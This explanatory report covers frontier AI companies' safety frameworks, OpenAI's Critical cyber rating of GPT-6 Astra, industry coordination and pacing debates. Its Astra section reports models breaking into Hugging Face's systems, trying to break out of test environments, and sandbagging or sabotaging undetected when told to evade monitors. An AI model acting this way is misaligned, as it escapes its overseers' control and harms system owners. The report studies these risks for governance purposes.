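Frontier developers judge for themselves how dangerous their models are. Most have written a frontier safety framework, which lists the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. These frameworks affect how companies act. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some work on an unreleased model because its framework called for stronger safeguards. But executives make most of the decisions, including whether to rewrite the framework, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if its competitors carry on.

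The frameworks began as voluntary commitments. They have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and for laws in New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

### From choosing dangers to reporting on them

A company first decides which dangers to cover. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic restricts its models' cyber abilities by other means.

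If a company leaves a danger out of its safety framework, no test result can trigger the framework's safeguards against it. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). OpenAI said its framework covers a specific class of severe harms and that persuasion did not fit the definition. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing to OpenAI's earlier threshold, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its list, and neither company needed anyone else's approval for its decision.

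Next, the company sets thresholds, which describe in words how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. These are hard to define, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, fitting two years of progress into one, and automation is a plausible cause. If more computing and better algorithms normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, they would have to make it 9² = 81 times more effective in a year to meet this condition.

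In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a large speedup in research from AI tools would not count as a doubling if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress steady, because the company would then expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Staff then test the model and compare its scores with the thresholds. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model answers 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI set the warning level at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.8%, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Because a model may refuse questions it could answer, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, which was 63.1%.

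Test scores alone rarely settle whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI set provisional warning levels for several tests of more advanced biological abilities after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that the levels were difficult to choose. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

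If a model crosses a threshold, the company must decide which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. Anthropic used to list specific controls for each level of danger, but now mostly asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets staff adopt better methods as they appear. It also makes violations harder for outsiders to prove, because the strength of an argument is more open to dispute than whether a company has installed a particular control.

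Approval comes next. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

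Finally, the company reports what it found. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It may remove sensitive passages, but it must disclose each removal and give the full text to at least 200 employees.

### The three leading frameworks

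| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Known and novel biological or chemical weapons; AI sabotage; automated research | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels", plus "tracked capability levels" in some areas |
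| Required response | Maintain protections against weapons misuse; publish a risk analysis; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Approved safety case before broad release |
| Outside review | Compulsory if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information; Anthropic's trust can also request it | Outside experts advise and test; leadership decides | "Where required or appropriate" |
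| Power to change the document | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the trust | The company, which is writing a revision | The company, which has published four versions since May 2024 |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) demands the least outside review of the three. The company's *Frontier Safety* page provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate", which lets the company decide when to involve outsiders unless the law requires it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new tracked levels and a stricter security standard, but found the governance section thin and concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

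OpenAI's framework has changed least often, although the company now considers it inadequate. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It is also somewhat unclear who carries out the framework day to day. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

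Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but also lets it relax rules that have become inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months. Anthropic argued that short deadlines led to rushed, poorer tests. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Other changes have made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request an external review.

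### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Frameworks at other companies vary more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them. All 12 include provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, but only eight, including Meta's but not xAI's, set conditions for halting development. METR also does not list xAI among the companies whose policies cover how often to test a model or how to ensure that tests bring out the model's full abilities.

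Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the compromise of a well-protected corporate network. If a model would "uniquely" enable one of these outcomes and Meta cannot reduce the risk, development should stop. The word "uniquely" matters because a dangerous model might not meet this condition if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

xAI set numerical limits in its framework of August 2025. One of them required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier. Anyone with access to the model can check such a limit, but a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass.

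None of METR's 12 companies is from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, three of the leading Chinese developers, had not published comparable frameworks by the end of 2025. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that no developer should accept. Companies can use it as a model but are not required to follow it.

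### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented example of a framework in use at its highest level. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

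After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. It announced the finding the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for certainty, it tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standard.

OpenAI had another reason to hurry because a different unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covered. OpenAI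 restarted the large run on 28 August. Because the incident and the rating came so close together, it is hard to say how much of the delay the framework alone would have caused.

OpenAI meanwhile gathered more evidence on Astra's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. That score may be too high, because Astra's training data could have included information about the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

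Internal experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, Astra took 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

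Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The evidence left room for judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's system card describes only two in its expert tests. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings to justify a lower rating, but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Evidence that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 supports this decision. Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error had given the model extra access.

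A Critical rating does not forbid release. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough. They included:

- **Refusals.** Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol.
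- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors look for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and can stop a task.
- **Limited access.** OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, to be followed by vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for working demonstrations of an attack under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

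Four outside companies tried to get around the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI found new methods in its own searches and acted to block them.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without getting caught. OpenAI considered this acceptable partly because Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave. In tests that tempted a model to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, Sol tried to break in 56% of the time and Astra never did.

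The framework led OpenAI to delay and restrict a commercially important model, and OpenAI published enough for outsiders to follow most of its reasoning. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for when a risk is "sufficiently" small, so someone who thinks the loss of monitorability should have blocked the release can't point to a rule that OpenAI broke.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

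This makes sense if the dangerous ability is already widely available, because withholding it then does little good. But OpenAI would judge all of these conditions itself, while losing customers to the less careful rival. If several companies had such a clause, each could justify relaxing its safety rules by pointing out that the others had relaxed theirs.

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, announced in February 2026, replaced this promise with two lists (Anthropic, 2026). One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

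Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics think Anthropic gave up its most important promise just as it might have had to keep it. According to The Next Web, a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision.

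Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay, but they apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold, and only in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it believes its lead is no longer significant.
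- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers the case that worries critics most, in which Anthropic and a careless rival are equally advanced. One such rival would void the second commitment, which requires evidence about all rivals. Anthropic also promises to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at reasonable cost, but not to delay a model for it. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, which does not commit it to pausing.

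Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company would not stop the others, but it omits the effects the old promise could have before any pause. A credible promise to stop gives governments a warning they can act on and gives rivals a reason to make the same promise. A conditional promise is less effective at both, because nobody outside the company can tell in advance whether the conditions will apply.

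The new policy adds some safeguards against misuse of this argument. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals create similar risks anyway, it must compare its protections with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that already exists.

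### What boards, committees and trusts can stop

Anthropic has the most elaborate internal oversight of the three companies. For an ordinary Risk Report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to protect the company's public mission. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so would presumably decide whether the argument's role was major.

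The trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But the company does not have to follow their advice, and the board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but does not need its approval.

The trust's greatest power is choosing directors. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trust could replace directors who ignored a serious danger, but that would probably take too long to stop a particular release. Fortune also reported that the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else and that the trust's power can be amended.

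OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The company said in September 2024 that a separate board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, would have the power to delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. A committee of directors is more independent than a group of employees, but it relies heavily on staff to tell it about problems.

Google DeepMind's governance body can block a broad release, but its members work inside the company, which has no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

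Anthropic employees can also report possible violations anonymously. The company promises to protect those who do, and sends the board a summary of the reports every quarter. About once a year, it hires an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not consider whether the resulting decisions were right, so a company that followed every step could pass even if it released a dangerous model.

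### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes grades for companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire and organised the evidence under 35 indicators. Eight outside experts then graded eight companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

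| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D− |

No company got more than a D for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling AI much more capable than people. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between a C+ and a C is too small, because it depends on a few experts' marks and how the institute combines them.

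The index partly measures openness, so a company that takes precautions but publishes little will get a lower grade than it deserves. A company with an impressive framework may not follow it, and experts who work from documents cannot see whether staff ran every test properly or executives ignored a warning. The grades also predate Anthropic's February decision and the Astra release, so they are a poor guide to how the companies compare now.

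## How AI companies coordinate with one another

AI companies warn one another about attacks and dangerous abilities through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. They occasionally test each other's models or announce a discovery together. They have not agreed to slow down, although the heads of several companies said in September 2026 that they wanted to. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, and antitrust law could make a joint slowdown illegal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, but it is unclear what the body could do to a company that ignored its standards.

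### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The member companies fund and oversee the Forum, and a small staff does the daily work, so it is somewhat independent of any single company but not of the industry. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside research, such as new tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. The fund is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving alone planned to spend on AI safety in 2026.

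The Forum's most practical work is sharing information. Its staff spent about a year with the members' experts and lawyers settling what companies could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, that could defeat a model's safeguards
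- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be responsible and how they operate
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or acting without human control

Only Forum members receive this information. Suppose staff at one company find a prompt that makes their model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. They can send it to their counterparts at the other companies, who try it on their own models and block it if it works. This takes the sender very little effort, but sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has not announced any duty to act on a warning.

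In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate purpose or an attack. The update gave no figures for how many warnings members sent or how quickly recipients acted, so outsiders can't tell how much the exchange has improved safety.

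The Forum also planned a trial with frontier developers that are not members. This could matter more than further sharing among the members, because an attacker whose method stops working on six companies' models can try it on a seventh company's.

In 2026 members also shared information about attempts to copy their models. One method is distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Companies have both a commercial reason to cooperate against this and a safety reason, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

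### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more closely in summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the companies wanted to find problems their own tests might have missed. They tested publicly available models for misalignment and made-up facts, and published their results on 27 August.

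OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. Anthropic was willing to publish a result that favoured its rival, which suggests that the exercise was more than advertising.

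The tests came too late to affect any release, however, because customers were already using the models. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model. He argues that they understand the technology better than officials do and "have an incentive to keep the others honest" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). But competitors would also have an incentive to exaggerate a fault that might delay a rival's product, and developers may not want to show them an unreleased model.

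### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is the clearest recent example of rival developers handling a dangerous discovery together.

Security researchers handle such discoveries through a standard procedure called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw privately tells whoever can fix it, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. This works well for a flaw in a web browser, because one company can send every user an update. But no single company can fix a flaw in the mathematics behind an encryption method. People have to replace the method in every system that uses it, which can take years.

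Researchers don't need to keep a discovery secret if it affects no system in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which threatened a working system. One significantly weakened HAWK, a newly designed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

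The findings announced in December do concern cryptography in current use. The joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published, describes how the companies handled them:

1. Researchers at each company found weaknesses while testing the abilities of unreleased models.
2. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when.
3. On 2 December the government announced the discoveries and urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.
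4. On 5 December the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards.

The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. The warning is more credible because they are willing to pay for a faster move.

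Several conditions made this agreement easier to reach. Each company had its own findings, so neither could count on keeping such knowledge to itself, and either could have undermined the other's caution by publishing. Both rely on this cryptography. Keeping the methods secret did not require either company to delay a product or turn away a customer. They also shared a political interest. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) reports that they were resisting calls to restrict cryptographic research by American AI companies.

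The government also gave both companies a place to report and a reason to follow the same timetable. The companies have not explained how they learned of each other's findings, but officials who had heard from both could have put them in touch. Their cooperation was therefore voluntary but involved the government.

The announcement went badly. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December that seemed to disagree. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA called the findings "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret.

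People spent the next three days guessing which methods had failed and whether banks were at risk. Anthropic had also just published research on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, so people could easily conclude that the replacement was broken too. The joint statement explained that the two sets of findings were unrelated, but a statement on 2 December could have prevented some of the confusion.

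Secrecy also prevents most cryptographers from checking the findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). But Bitcoin owners, for example, still do not know whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects their holdings.

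### The September calls for a slowdown

Slowing down is a much bigger commitment for a company than making a joint announcement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no developer could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. The table gives an example with two developers, using invented scores for how much each values each outcome.

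| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore gets one more point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 points each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed down. Suppose they then sign an agreement with a penalty for racing. If the penalty is more than one point and neither can cheat unnoticed, each does better by slowing down. An effective agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating and a reason not to cheat.

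Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger.

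Amodei was not asking companies to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

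Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. It did not promise to slow down by any particular amount, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies "will require government support". This was consistent with the company's earlier statement, recounted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

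Other company heads responded within days. The table draws mainly on Huamani's account of their positions.

| Company head | Offer or proposal | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company; slower progress | Evaluators unconditionally; slower progress through coordination between companies and countries |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The same access for evaluators; slower progress | Progress would remain rapid; OpenAI wanted national rules but would also work with other developers without government support |
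| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Support for Amodei's direction; a standards body | Details still to be worked out |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Support for Amodei's essay; testing by competitors | A suggestion, not a commitment |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Support for "deliberate pacing" and evaluators inside companies | A handful of companies must not control the process |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No joint slowdown | Each company should move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely |

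Altman explicitly promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which he called Amodei's idea great and wrote that "we will do the same". Stan reported that Altman also told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. Outsiders can check whether a company has admitted evaluators, but it is much harder to check whether it is moving more slowly than it otherwise would have.

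Zuckerberg argued that companies already had good reason to be careful because they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Liability encourages caution, but a company pays only after the harm has happened, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed a slowdown and said market forces made new regulation unnecessary. Developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down.

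Some critics doubted the motives of the companies that wanted to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit it most. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

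### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay setting out five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

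*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also announced two measures of its own. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. That wait is less than a quarter of the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed.

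In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day offer inadequate. He compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposed that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

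Even that may overstate the effect, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait and prepare experiments to run as soon as it ends. The six-week delay is probably a greater burden on the company, since it holds back a whole model. Anthropic called the waiting period an experiment and "a first small step", which is a fair description. The waiting period shows that a developer can adopt a specific limit without waiting for its competitors, but it does not bind those competitors.

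### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law is one reason the companies made separate promises instead of signing a joint one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. These usually include agreements to limit output, and a pact to stop developing and releasing models closely resembles such an agreement.

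Safety might not be a sufficient defence even under the rule of reason. An engineering association once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected that argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never done business with them. But their lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

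The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The table shows Felstead's assessment of different kinds of pause and adds two forms of cooperation that developers already practise.

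| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical details of attacks and vulnerabilities | Low, if companies keep prices and product plans out of it | Does not limit what anyone sells |
| Testing each other's public models | Low | Each company still decides what to release |
| Each developer decides for itself to pause | Low | No agreement between competitors |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Intermediate | One company's failed test can stop another company's work |
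| Developers formally agree to pause together | High | A court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| A law requires every developer to pause | Very low | The companies are obeying the law, not making a private agreement |

The features that make a pause effective also increase the legal risk. In the earlier example, the two developers needed a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. A court could treat both as evidence that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

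Official antitrust guidance is most helpful for cooperation whose legality is already fairly clear. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing genuine information about cyber threats. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 had opened a public inquiry into new ones. Several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI developers. Anthropic has also called for guidance on what the law permits, and a March article in Lawfare proposed legal safe harbours, which would protect companies that followed set conditions.

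Felstead argues for a narrow exemption because a general one could provide cover for ordinary collusion. The simplest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold, but Felstead considers that unlikely in the near term.

Legal clarity alone would probably not produce a slowdown. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that none did because none could be confident that the others would follow. Antitrust law also does not explain why Anthropic chose to wait 14 days instead of 60, since a company may slow down by itself as much as it likes.

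### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to agree on common standards, which would restrict competition less directly than a joint pause. The plan began in July 2026, when Hassabis proposed an American organisation to test leading models before release. He wanted it to resemble FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, and expected industry to provide most of the funding because testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

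The government was at first interested in an independent AI regulator. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering one that would take advice from industry. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the companies and the administration could soon agree on one.

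The White House drafted an executive order, but Stan reported that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it became more involved. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes". The companies went ahead without a federal role and tentatively named their new AI safety organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

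According to 李, the planned Authority would do four main things:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors

This would go well beyond the Forum's work, but when The Information described the plan in September, the companies had not settled some basic questions, including whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members of the working group thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complex models and wanted to add more tests. They had not decided how to divide the work.

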